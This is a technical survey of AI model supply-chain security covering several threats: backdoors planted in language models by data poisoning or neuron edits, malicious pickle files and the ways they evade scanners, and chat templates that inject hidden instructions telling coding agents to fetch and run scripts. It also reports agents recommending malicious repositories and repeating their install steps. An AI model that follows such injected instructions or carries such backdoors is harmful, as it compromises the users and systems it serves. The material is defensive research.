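The number of examples also depends on the trigger, judging by Kaneko's later experiments. With the secret-position trigger, models fine-tuned on 100 triggers scored only 53% to 62%, where guessing would score 50%, and 1,000 triggers raised this to between 68% and 83%. When the trigger required several separate phrases to appear together, the attacker needed more examples as the number of phrases grew. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the amount of poisoned data needed for one simple backdoor stayed nearly constant as models and datasets grew, but the figure of 250 is therefore not a general threshold for all triggers.

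### Cheap backdoors in coding models

Somebody who fine-tunes a model and publishes the result controls all the fine-tuning data, so they can add poisoned examples without having to sneak them in. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the security company Semgrep, tested this kind of attack. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, she needed only ten poisoned examples to make an open-weight model reliably write code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on the user's machine. The experiment took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones.

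AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a similar demonstration on five open-weight models, with one small fine-tuning run for each. Every model the author validated acquired the same backdoor. The trigger could be a general concept that the model recognises from many small cues, so searching the prompts or training data for one suspicious phrase would find nothing.

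Security companies benefit from alarming demonstrations, and neither account is as rigorous as the study by Souly and colleagues, which trained 72 models. Still, both are consistent with the finding that a small number of examples can be enough in fine-tuning. If the accounting team's coding agent used such a model, the agent could write vulnerable code, a tired engineer could approve it, and the build service would then issue accurate provenance for the resulting container.

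### Searching weights without an original

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in open-weight language models. The tester needs the model's files but doesn't have to know the trigger or the malicious behaviour. As The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. It works in three stages:

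1. It gets the model to reproduce text that it memorised during training.
2. It picks out short strings that could be triggers.
3. It scores each string by its effect on the model. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output much less random.

The scanner gives the tester a ranked list of possible triggers. It does not have to recover the exact phrase, because a partial or slightly altered trigger often sets off the backdoor too. Promptfoo's *LLM Backdoor Trigger Reconstruction*, which may summarise the same research, lists several models that the researchers tested, including a Gemma model with 270 million weights and a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion.

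Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A coding model that writes a different flaw each time would probably be harder to catch. The Hacker News repeats Microsoft's claim of a low false-positive rate without giving a figure, but the exact rate matters. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 models in a registry have backdoors, and a scanner catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 backdoored models and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its warnings would be correct.

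Kaneko tested an older tool, Piccolo, and made the defender's task easier by supplying the exact malicious response in advance. Each trigger consisted of one to ten phrases, all of which had to appear. Kaneko used Piccolo to find likely triggers, checked them on the backdoored model, and trained a second model on the results to recognise the trigger. For triggers of one or two phrases, this worked as well as training on correct answers taken from the attacker's own definition. For three to eight phrases, it needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten phrases, most attempts failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

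### Comparing a model with its signed original

A backdoor is much easier to detect if the tester has an unaltered copy of the model. Standard safety tests can miss one, as in the attack described in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Microsoft's researchers planted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten *neurons*, small units within the model that each have their own weights. They chose neurons that rarely activate, so the model behaved normally in the tests. In one example, a change of date caused an agent to download and run the attacker's code. The attack required no training, but the attacker had to be able to change the stored weights, for instance through a stolen account or a compromised pipeline.

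If the accounting team uses its base model unchanged, comparing digests is enough to reveal such an edit. After fine-tuning, the digest will differ anyway, so the team has to compare the weights themselves. For each neuron, it could calculate

*r* = ‖*w′* − *w*‖ / ‖*w*‖

where *w* is the list of the neuron's weights in the original model, *w′* is the same list in the suspect model, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list treated as a vector. Microsoft says that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons show large changes in a few places. A model with eight billion weights might have 450,000 neurons. If *r* were about 0.01 for nearly all of them and above 1 for eight, the team would have good reason to examine those eight.

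Advanced AI agents could also spot such edits when Microsoft's researchers asked them to look, but reliable detection required the original weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said no scan could prove beyond doubt that a model is safe. Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update.

The comparison depends on having a genuine original. An attacker who controls the team's storage could edit both copies so that they appear to match. If the developer signed the original, or the team saved its digest somewhere else, the team can check its copy before comparing.

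Comparing weights is much less useful when the attacker fine-tuned the model on poisoned data, because the backdoor is part of a broad change that looks like ordinary fine-tuning. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, by sshh12, describes a backdoored version of a coding model with seven billion weights, made by modifying its first layer. A plot of the difference from the original shows that the weights changed, but nothing about what the changes do.

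The team may also have no clean original. If the developer trained the base model on poisoned data, the signed release already contains the backdoor, so the comparison will not reveal it. A distilled model has new weights, so the team cannot subtract the larger model's weights from them.

### Tracing a behaviour to its data

Suppose customers report that Assistant 2.0 gives the wrong bank details whenever they mention a certain supplier. The team now knows the trigger and the behaviour, and can use its records to find the cause. Cesarano and Monperrus describe tools such as DVC and lakeFS, which save each version of a dataset under an immutable reference. If the team has kept 16 versions and a checkpoint trained on each, it can try the trigger on a checkpoint halfway through the series, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat. Four tests are enough to find the first version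 that produced the behaviour.

Comparing that version with the previous one might reveal 300 new examples from one contractor. It might also show that nobody deliberately added anything malicious. Cesarano and Monperrus note that changing a setting in data-collection software can alter a dataset even if its sources and the training code stay the same.

The team can then test its suspicion by fine-tuning the base model again without the new examples. If the behaviour disappears, those examples probably contributed to it. A small fine-tuning run takes little compute, but the team has to start from the original base model because continuing from the affected checkpoint could preserve the backdoor.

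This search can mislead the team if an attacker spreads the poison over several batches. Suppose the backdoor needs 250 examples and a contractor adds 100 in each of three batches, so the behaviour first appears after the third. If the team removes only that batch, the retrained assistant behaves normally, but 200 poisoned examples remain and another 50 would bring the backdoor back. The team should therefore use the poisoned examples from the third batch to search the earlier batches. The defender in Kaneko's proof needs examples like these, so with enough of them the team could also train a program to recognise variations of the trigger.

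Removing a backdoor without this information is less certain. Souly and colleagues gave one model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at rates that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Vaughan (2026) describes an August 2026 study in which Huang and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from tool-using agents without knowing the trigger, and calls the results encouraging but incomplete.

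Sometimes people discover the bad data first and then struggle to find the affected models. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could list all the image generators derived from it. Lineage records would have made such a list possible, at least for developers who kept them.

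If the search leads back to the base model's training data, the accounting team cannot afford to retrain the base model without that data. It would have to choose a different base model, repeat the fine-tuning, and replace the adapters and smaller models it had built on the old one.

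## Experiments on malicious model files, scanners and the cost of verification

A malicious model file can run an attacker's code as soon as somebody loads it, without the trigger that a backdoor needs. The code has the same access as the person or program that loaded the file, which for the accounting team might include the cloud keys. Researchers have tested how reliably scanners find such code.

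### Why loading a model can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and developers have long used it for model weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loading program follows to rebuild an object. Some instructions supply data, such as a number or a piece of text, and others call a named Python function with given inputs. Legitimate files need such calls, for instance to turn a long row of numbers back into a table with the right dimensions. But an attacker who writes the file can choose a function that runs commands on the computer. The commands run during loading, before anyone uses the model, and the model may work normally afterwards.

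A *restricted loader* reduces this danger by calling only functions on an approved list. PyTorch has used one by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025, although users can switch it off.

A model can also come with its own Python code. Hugging Face's Transformers library includes the code for popular model designs, but the publisher of a new design may need to add Python files to the model's repository. The library downloads and runs these files only if the user turns on the setting *trust_remote_code*. A user who turns it on trusts the publisher as much as they would trust the author of any Python package they install.

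A *chat template* is a short program, stored as text, that turns a conversation into the single string a model reads. It marks where each message begins and can contain conditions. For example, if a customer mentions invoices, a malicious template could add a hidden instruction to recommend a certain supplier. Libraries normally prevent templates from running commands on the computer, but they cannot prevent them from changing the prompt, because templates are meant to build it. The weights stay the same, so comparing them with the original would not detect the attack.

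### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

The Safetensors format stores only tables of numbers and their descriptions. A header at the start of the file lists each table's name, dimensions, number type and position in the file, and the numbers follow. The format has no way to specify a function to call, so a correctly written loader doesn't run any code from the file.

The safetensors format removes the danger of pickle instructions but leaves several others. A safetensors file can store backdoored weights as easily as clean ones. The same repository may also contain Python files, a chat template and settings, which the format does not protect. As with any file format, a bug in the loader could also let a malformed file do harm.

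Converting an old pickle file to safetensors usually means loading the pickle first, which would run any malicious code in it. The accounting team should therefore do the conversion on a disposable machine without credentials or internet access.

### Tests of model-file scanners

Many models still come as pickle files, so people scan them. *PickleBall* (2025) tested several tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless model files, and *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) used the same files to compare its own tool, ModelShield, with others. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling examine a file without loading it, while ModelShield monitors what the file does as it loads.

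| Tool | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 5 | 16 |
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 |
| ModelShield | 37 | 0 |
| Fickling | 82 | 252 |

PickleScan missed about 6% of the malicious files and ModelScan about 11%. Both scanners flagged the same 16 harmless files, which use a common Python function that is on the scanners' lists of dangerous functions. Running both scanners would have produced no more false alarms than running one, and would have missed at most five malicious files.

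Fickling did poorly mostly because of compatibility problems. It could not read PyTorch's archive format and crashed on some instructions. Another tool, DynaHug, flagged all 336 files because it had learned what normal loading looks like from text-generation models alone.

ModelShield raised no false alarms, which is useful to a team that has to investigate every warning, but it missed 44% of the malicious files. Zero false alarms in 252 is also compatible with an actual rate of up to about 1.2%, which is still high for a large registry.

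These scores depend on the version of each tool and on how researchers label the files. ModelScan flagged no harmless files in *PickleBall*'s earlier test, but it may have added the common function to its list since then. The later comparison describes one of the missed files as mislabelled. *PickleBall* discusses a file whose payload would not run in an ordinary load, but which a second malicious file could load in a different way. A scanner that examines one file at a time could reasonably call that file harmless.

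The malicious files that escaped PickleScan and ModelScan used several kinds of evasion:

- They called a harmful function that was missing from the scanner's list.
- They reached a harmful function indirectly, through a module that the scanner allowed.
- They hid the payload inside another layer of data.
- They made the scanner stop reading before it reached the payload.
- They produced the harmful code only at run time.

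Restricted loaders avoid most of these problems because they allow only functions on an approved list, so they do not have to recognise an attack. *PickleBall* tested several, including its own, and none let any of the malicious files through. But they can refuse a harmless model that needs a function not on the list, and a user in a hurry may then switch the restriction off.

*DITTO* (2026) also tries to reduce false alarms, but by considering how a file uses a suspicious function, because rebuilding a harmless model sometimes requires a function that attacks also use. Its benchmark contains 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones, ranging from 42 bytes to 31.7 gigabytes.

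Users of model-sharing sites also see only a short label from the scanners, and "Safe" may mean only that no scanner could read the file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested such scanners with malicious files in the formats of Keras and Skops, two tools for building or saving models. PickleScan classified every test file as "not a pickle", including one that was a pickle, because it relied on the file's name. Two malicious Skops files were labelled "Safe" although none of the site's scanners could read Skops files. Harmless Keras models were labelled "Unsafe" if they contained a *Lambda layer*, which holds Python code written by the model's author.

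### Attackers who test their own files

A test on a fixed set of files cannot measure how well a scanner would perform against an attacker trying to beat it. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling are open-source tools, so an attacker can run them privately and upload only a file that passes. If each new disguise had a 5 in 84 chance of passing PickleScan, the share that passed in the test, the attacker would need about 17 attempts on average and would have about a 95% chance of succeeding within 50. A real attacker would probably need fewer attempts, because the scanner's source code shows which functions it looks for.

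The choice of test files also tends to favour the scanners. *DITTO*'s malicious samples cover known types of attack, and a malicious file must be detected before anyone can add it to a benchmark. Detection rates for new attacks are therefore probably lower than those in the table. How much lower depends on how hard attackers try, which a laboratory test cannot measure.

Scanning is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and catches attackers who reuse old methods. But the accounting team should not load a pickle file on a machine that holds its publishing token just because the file has passed a scan. If the team accepts only safetensors files, an attacker cannot get code into the weights by disguising it better, and would have to try another route, such as the Python files in the repository.

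### Flaws in the custom-code safeguard

In 2026 researchers at the security company Zafran found that flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image-generation models, let attackers run custom code even when users had not agreed to it. The library has about seven million downloads a month. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three high-severity vulnerabilities, one of which covers three variants. All three arose because the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so an attacker could make the library load code that it had not checked.

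In one case, the check and the loader used different rules to decide which file to look for, so a repository could pass the check and still contain a file that the loader would run. One variant avoided the check entirely when a user loaded a model from a copy on disk.

Another flaw depended on timing. The library requested the model's settings twice and checked only the first response. An attacker who changed the settings between the two requests, a gap of about 0.3 seconds in Zafran's tests, could get code past the check. This worked only on a user's first download of the model, but the owner of a popular repository could make the change briefly, reverse it and try again. Suppose that 100,000 people a day download a model for the first time, or about 1.2 a second. Each change would catch an average of

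1.2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.35 downloads

so three changes would be enough for about one victim.

Pinning the model to one commit should prevent the timing attack, because both requests would then return the same settings. Pinning would not help if the chosen commit already contained the malicious file. Safetensors would not help in any of these cases, because the attacker's code was outside the weights.

Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March, and Hugging Face released a fixed version, 0.38.0, on 1 May. The new version performs the check at the step that loads the code. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face's security team acknowledged, according to Mascellino. Until a team installs such a fix, its protection depends on what the loading program can access.

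### Signing only part of a release

Arif and colleagues built an attack that leaves the model unchanged. It uses files outside the signature, namely a settings file and the *wrapper*, the program that formats the prompt and can edit the reply. They tested it with 15 models, including small open models, models that read images, and commercial models such as GPT-4o.

The wrapper contains a hidden marker. The settings file contains a digest of the wrapper and a *keyed digest* of the marker, which nobody can compute without a secret key. After the model has answered, the wrapper does the following:

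1. It computes the keyed digest of the marker and compares it with the one in the settings file.
2. It computes the digest of its own text and compares that too.
3. If both match, it changes the reply. Otherwise it passes the reply on unchanged.

The two digests in the settings are meaningless without the wrapper, which doesn't itself show the values it checks for. For safety, the main experiment only added a visible banner to the reply. The table gives the share of cases in which the change survived each defence, as a range across the 15 models.

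| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 90–100% |
| Inspecting the settings file | 71–80% |
| Scanning the wrapper | 69–78% |
| Filtering prompts and replies | 66–76% |
| Signing the weights, container or package, but not the wrapper and settings | 73–82% |

The last row probably overstates the benefit of partial signing. The two comparisons gave the correct result every time, and Arif and colleagues attribute failures to how other software displayed, processed or filtered the replies. A signature check on the weights does not examine the wrapper, so it has no obvious way to make the banner disappear. Teams should assume that partial signing does not protect against this attack.

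Arif and colleagues say the attack is impossible "by construction" if the publisher signs the weights, wrapper and settings together and the user's system checks all of them when the model runs. They argue this from how signatures work and did not measure it. The argument is sound when the attacker edits somebody else's release but, as with any signature, fails when the attacker is the signer.

The attack is also difficult in practice because the secret key is not in the published files. Somebody has to supply it on the victim's machine, for instance through a deployment setting, and an attacker who can do that already has some control over the deployment. The attacker could instead put a simpler condition in the wrapper that needs no key, but a reviewer would find that condition more easily.

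The attack had little effect on test scores. Accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%, because the scoring program looked for the answer and ignored the banner. An automated quality test of this kind would probably not reveal the attack. Subtler changes succeeded less often. Reordering recommendations worked in 17% of cases and reordering citations in fewer than 1%, mainly because few replies contained a suitable list.

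If the accounting team signs its container, the signature protects a wrapper and chat template stored inside it. But many teams keep settings outside the container so that they can change them without rebuilding it, and those files need their own signature or digest. Arif and colleagues also propose checking the wrapper's digest each time the model answers and logging the result. In their tests, this check blocked the altered wrapper and added less than 0.5% to the response time.

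### What it costs to check a model

Checking a digest means reading the whole file, so the cost grows with the size of the model. Suppose that a developer has a one-terabyte checkpoint and can read and hash it at 2 gigabytes a second. In a single stream this takes

1,000 GB ÷ 2 GB/s = 500 seconds

or a little over eight minutes. With 16 ideal streams it would take 500 ÷ 16, or about 31 seconds, but the storage would have to deliver 32 gigabytes a second. The developer would also have to hash the pieces separately and combine their digests in a manifest or Merkle tree, because SHA-256 needs the result of each step before it can start the next. At the single-stream speed, the accounting team's 16-gigabyte base model would take eight seconds.

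A program can also compute the digest while the file is downloading. Kliukovkin measured this on a rented server with eight virtual processors, 32 gigabytes of memory and a fairly slow disk. The files were the size of models with roughly 1 billion, 7 billion and 70 billion weights.

| File size | Download only | Hash during download | Hash after download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | 1.4 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s |
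| 14 GB | 190.3 s | 190.4 s | 203.6 s |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 s | 2,219.8 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing the two larger files during the download added no noticeable time, because the processor was faster than the disk. Hashing the largest file afterwards added almost 20 minutes, because the file did not fit in memory and the server had to read all of it from the disk again. With a much faster disk and network, the processor could become the bottleneck, and hashing would then slow the download. Kliukovkin was testing his own proposal, but he published the data and the test software so that others can repeat the measurements. He did not time the signature check, which should take about the same time for a model of any size.

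Delivering the model as a container image lets existing cluster software check the image's digest, and each server keeps a copy. In Kliukovkin's tests, the first start with the 140-gigabyte file took about 76 minutes, compared with 39 minutes for an ordinary download, because the server wrote the data to disk twice. Later starts on the same server took 12 seconds, whereas the ordinary method downloaded everything again and took 41 minutes. A company that often restarts its models on the same servers could therefore save time by choosing the method that is easier to verify.

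Developers who want to check a model every time they load it may prefer to use the GPU, which can hash thousands of pieces at once. Gan and Ghodsi compared their system, Sentry, running on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU, with ordinary hashing on a 64-core processor. The largest model they tested, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion weights and took up 8.6 gigabytes. The processor took up to 26 seconds to hash it, depending on the hash function. Sentry's fastest method was between 11 and 269 times faster than the processor across the models and hash functions they tried.

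The 269-fold gain was for SHA-3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, which many processors have special instructions to compute, the gain on the same GPU ranged from 1.1 to 30 times, depending on the model and how Sentry arranged the work. The comparison also favours the GPU because the ordinary method hashed the model as a single stream, so it could not make full use of the 64 cores.

Sentry hashes the weights after they reach the GPU's memory, so an attacker has much less opportunity to change them between the check and their use. But its digest describes the weights in memory and not the files on disk, so the publisher has to sign that digest specially. The digest also does not cover the chat template or the wrapper, so Sentry alone would not stop the attack by Arif and colleagues.

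Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose combining GPU hashing with hardware attestation, which they say would cut the time needed to verify a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. This is plausible but best treated as an estimate. They give the connection between a computer's main memory and its GPU a speed of 32 gigabytes a second, so moving 100 gigabytes would take at least three seconds and moving a terabyte about 31. Reading from storage would often be slower still. The attestation also depends on hardware features that were not yet available when they wrote.

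Datasets are harder to check during training because the training program shuffles the examples, and an ordinary digest changes with their order. Sentry instead hashes each example separately and adds the results:

*L* = *h*(*x*₁) + *h*(*x*₂) + … + *h*(*x*ₙ)

Here *h*(*x*ᵢ) is the digest of example *i*, treated as a short list of numbers, and the program discards any part of a sum that overflows. The total doesn't depend on the order of the examples, but it changes if the program skips an example or reads one twice. With small batches of images, this check and the signature check took 13% of the data-loading time on the GPU, compared with 41% for the ordinary method on the CPU.

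The 64-byte total is probably too short to stop a determined attacker. Somebody who can replace many examples only has to find a set of replacements whose digests add up to the right total, which is much easier than matching a single digest. The check also finishes only after the program has read the whole dataset once. If the total is wrong, the model has already trained on the altered examples, and the developer has to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

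## Measurements of public registries and code repositories

To judge its risk, the accounting team needs to know how many models on a public registry are malicious and how often scanners miss them. It also needs to know how many publishers provide signatures and provenance records, because its checks are useless on a model that has neither.

### A scan of every public model on Hugging Face

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, run for the security site Malspark on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts. By the next day, people had downloaded the models 2,428 times. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the scan examined files without running them and covered 572,184 chat templates.

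One of the accounts, Mir2k, published two "uncensored" models, meaning models altered so that they refuse fewer requests. Both were GGUF files. The header of such a file contains the chat template and the position of each table of weights. Programs read the parts that the header lists and ignore anything after the last table, so extra data there doesn't affect the model or cause a warning. Mir2k used this space to hide a *remote access trojan*, a program that lets an attacker control somebody else's computer. The attack had three steps:

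1. Mir2k uploaded both models with the trojan inside and with harmless chat templates.
2. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced the templates. The new ones secretly told the model to start every reply with a line of PowerShell, a command language for Windows.
3. If a user pasted that line into PowerShell, it found the largest GGUF file in the user's folders, copied the trojan out of it and ran it.

The trojan could then steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. In one file, Mir2k had added half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, compression had removed the byte patterns that antivirus programs look for.

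Other reports give different dates for Mir2k's uploads. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* gives 14 and 16 November, while ThreatRoundup says the account created its repositories on 22 November. Düzgün, who analysed the files, says the templates changed days after the trojan was in place. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article by 黃 in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, says instead that the files were clean at first. Pinning an early version would have been a complete defence only if that version contained no trojan.

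An engineer who downloaded one of the models on 25 November and pinned it by digest would have kept out the new template, because any change to the template in a GGUF file changes the digest. But the trojan would already have been on the engineer's disk, and every later digest check would have succeeded. The trojan could not start by itself, although an attacker could still have persuaded the engineer to run the same line of PowerShell, for instance by email. An engineer who first downloaded the model on 27 November would have pinned both the trojan and the malicious template.

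Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, can remove the hidden program by rebuilding the file without the extra data. The weights stay the same, but a signature on the original file does not cover the new one. The Safetensors loader rejects files with extra data after the weights, but a separate template file can still be malicious.

The second account, timdedid, targeted coding agents. Its three models were identical copies under different names, so a registry could have blocked all three by blocking one digest. If a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for the agent to download and run a script. The user didn't have to paste anything, but the attack worked only if they had let the agent run commands.

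The download count had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed the models on 29 November, according to 黃. The number of downloads doesn't show how many people either attack harmed, because some people may have downloaded a model several times and many Mir2k users probably never pasted the command.

### Why five is a minimum

Düzgün looked for malicious chat templates and for data hidden in GGUF files. This method would miss a backdoor in the weights, a pickle file that runs commands, or a malicious script stored next to the model. Researchers found several of these on Hugging Face earlier in 2026.

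In March, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) described a repository that claimed to contain a Qwen2 model but held only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file, which gave an attacker remote control of a victim's computer. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days. Some of Hugging Face's scanners had reported no problem, and the others had not yet examined it. In May, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described pickle files that collected sensitive data when loaded. Hugging Face had labelled the repository containing them unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

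A much more popular repository imitated Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that removes personal information from text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) says that the repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and included a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), it topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. The attackers may have inflated both numbers to make the repository look trustworthy. Six more repositories contained a similar script.

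Hugging Face had removed the fake Privacy Filter long before November, so even a scan for malicious scripts would not have counted it. A scan on a single day finds only what is online that day. If malicious models of the kind Düzgün looked for stay online for an average of ten days, and there are usually five at a time, the number that attackers publish in a year is about

5 × 365/10 ≈ 180

If they stay online for eight months, the number is only seven or eight. Both lifetimes are plausible. Mir2k's models lasted one to two weeks, while two malicious pickle models found in early 2025 had apparently been online for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). The five models also came from only two people or groups, so a scan a month earlier or later might have found none or twenty.

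The total also depends on what researchers count. Days after Düzgün's scan, the security company JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face *Spaces* (pages for demonstrating models) that led visitors to malware disguised as tools for the game Roblox. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* says the attackers also created 201 model repositories, some of which were empty. The empty ones belong in a count of repositories that criminals use, even though downloading one would not harm an engineer. In 2024 JFrog had reported roughly 100 submissions to Hugging Face as harmful, but most appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users (Ars Technica's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024)).

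Two searches for malicious templates can disagree. *Canary*, an undated web page, claims 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models. Its definition may be broader than Düzgün's, because it includes templates that suppress content or respond differently depending on what the user typed. It also claims no false positives, but an unsigned page is weak evidence for that.

### False alarms across a whole registry

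Suppose that Hugging Face ran a scanner that caught all five of Düzgün's models and wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean repositories. It would produce

3,273,384 × 0.001 ≈ 3,273 false alarms

alongside the five real ones. Only 5 of the 3,278 alarms, or about 0.15%, would be correct. If an analyst needed 20 minutes to examine each alarm, finding the five models would take about 1,100 hours.

For half the alarms to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag at most about one clean repository in 650,000. To show this accuracy with 95% confidence, researchers would have to test a scanner on about two million harmless files and get no false alarms. ModelShield was tested on 252 harmless files and produced no false alarms.

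A second scanner could help if its errors were independent of the first's. In that case, if it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean repositories, both scanners would flag only about three of the same clean repositories. But scanners often make the same mistakes. PickleScan and ModelScan, for example, flagged the same 16 harmless files.

False alarms would be less of a problem for the accounting team than for the registry. If the team considers 20 models a year, a 0.1% error rate would produce one false alarm every 50 years on average, and the team could then choose a different model. An alarm would also be more likely to be correct for an uncensored model from a new account than for a well-known developer's official release.

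### Malicious repositories on GitHub

Attackers also create fake code repositories. In July 2026 the security company Island reported about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, belonging to about 6,600 accounts. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) reports that more than 800 of them claimed to offer *skills*, which are packaged instructions for an agent, or *MCP servers*, which connect agents to outside tools and data. Files in about 200 of the repositories were downloaded more than 14 million times in total, but this count does not show how many people ran the malware.

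Island also asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free MCP server for the retailer Walmart, and both recommended the same malicious repository as their first choice. In one test, Claude Code recommended a legitimate repository but also repeated installation steps from a malicious one, including advice to click past a Windows security warning. In other runs, Claude Code examined the malicious repository more closely and refused to recommend it. Island did not give a success rate, so the tests show that agents can make this mistake but not how often.

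Popularity is a poor guide here too. The Roblox attackers gave one another's repositories about 340,000 GitHub stars, or roughly 200 each. Public directories of AI tools also carried more than 600 listings for the repositories Island found, and some directories copied the malicious download link along with the description. Checking the download against a digest or signature from the same page would not have helped. To avoid these repositories, a team could follow Island's recommendation and let its agents install tools only from a reviewed list.

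### How complete AIBOMs are

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (July 2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman tested how much of an AIBOM a program could fill in from public information about a model. They collected records of 2,942,466 models on Hugging Face and ran OWASP's AIBOM generator on the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. These were only 3.3% of the registry, although both of Mir2k's models passed 100 downloads within about two weeks.

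The generator scores each AIBOM out of 100, and the average was 54.31. Every AIBOM received all 20 points for required fields. These fields identify the AIBOM itself, for instance by its format and serial number, and the generator can fill them in for any model. The *model card*, the publisher's description of a model, is worth 30 points, but this section was only 19.51% complete on average. The lowest total was 46.6 and the highest 68.7, so even a very poorly documented model could score close to 50.

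The table shows how many of the AIBOMs included some of the more useful information.

| Information | Share of AIBOMs |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risks | 9.76% |
| A meaningful description | 0.22% |

Almost every AIBOM had its description field filled in, but only 211 descriptions were more than a placeholder. A customer who checked only that the field was filled in would have accepted nearly all the AIBOMs.

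Seven model-card fields, including intended use and information about training, were missing from every AIBOM. It is very unlikely that none of 97,940 publishers described a model's intended use, so the generator probably failed to find or record it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction method may have affected the results. The missing fields are therefore weak evidence of what publishers document, but they show what a company relying on this generator would get.

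The missing datasets matter most for tracing poisoned data, because someone searching these AIBOMs for a poisoned dataset could not rule out the roughly 60% of models that list no datasets. Tracing is harder still for a model derived from another, because both publishers have to list their data. If each had an independent 39% chance of doing so, both would list their data about 15% of the time. Among models with a linked paper, 65% listed datasets, compared with 35% of the others.

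The fields that Erfan and colleagues report do not include a digest of the weights, so a model could score highly with an AIBOM that would not help anyone notice a swapped file.

### Disagreement between SBOM tools

The contents of an ordinary SBOM also depend on the tool that generates it. In *On the Correctness of Metadata-Based SBOM Generation* (2024), Yu, Song and colleagues ran four popular generators on 7,876 open-source projects in several programming languages. The generators listed different dependencies for the same projects, and all four missed some. One cause is that developers can declare dependencies in several ways, and each generator supports only some of them.

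Yu and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this by listing a malicious package in a form that the installer accepts but the SBOM tool skips, so the package would run in the product without appearing in its SBOM. This undermines CISA's assumption that a company can rule out a vulnerable package because its SBOM doesn't list it. The accounting team could run two generators and investigate any differences, but this would not reveal a package that both missed.

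### Publishing signatures and checking them

Most publishers sign only when a registry requires it or does it for them. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) found that nearly all packages on Maven Central, the main Java registry, had signatures, because Maven Central requires them. Signatures were rare on PyPI, the container registry Docker Hub and Hugging Face. The study also found that registry policy affected adoption more than news of attacks did. NVIDIA could sign all of its own models in the NGC catalogue because it controls both, whereas Hugging Face would have to persuade or require a very large number of publishers to sign.

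A signature is useful only if somebody can check it. PyPI used to let maintainers upload signatures made with PGP, an older system for signing files and email. When PyPI dropped PGP in May 2023, it reported that maintainers had uploaded about 50,000 signatures in three years, using 1,069 keys. About 30% of the keys were not on the main public servers where a user would look for them, and nearly half of the rest could not be used for a meaningful check, so a stranger could verify signatures with only around a third of the keys.

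PyPI began accepting attestations in November 2024 and reported that about 17% of the files uploaded in 2025 had one. Most of these attestations came from automated pipelines, which can create them without extra work for the maintainer. The figure counts uploads, so a project that publishes every day affects it much more than one that publishes once a year. The figure also doesn't measure how many users check the attestations.

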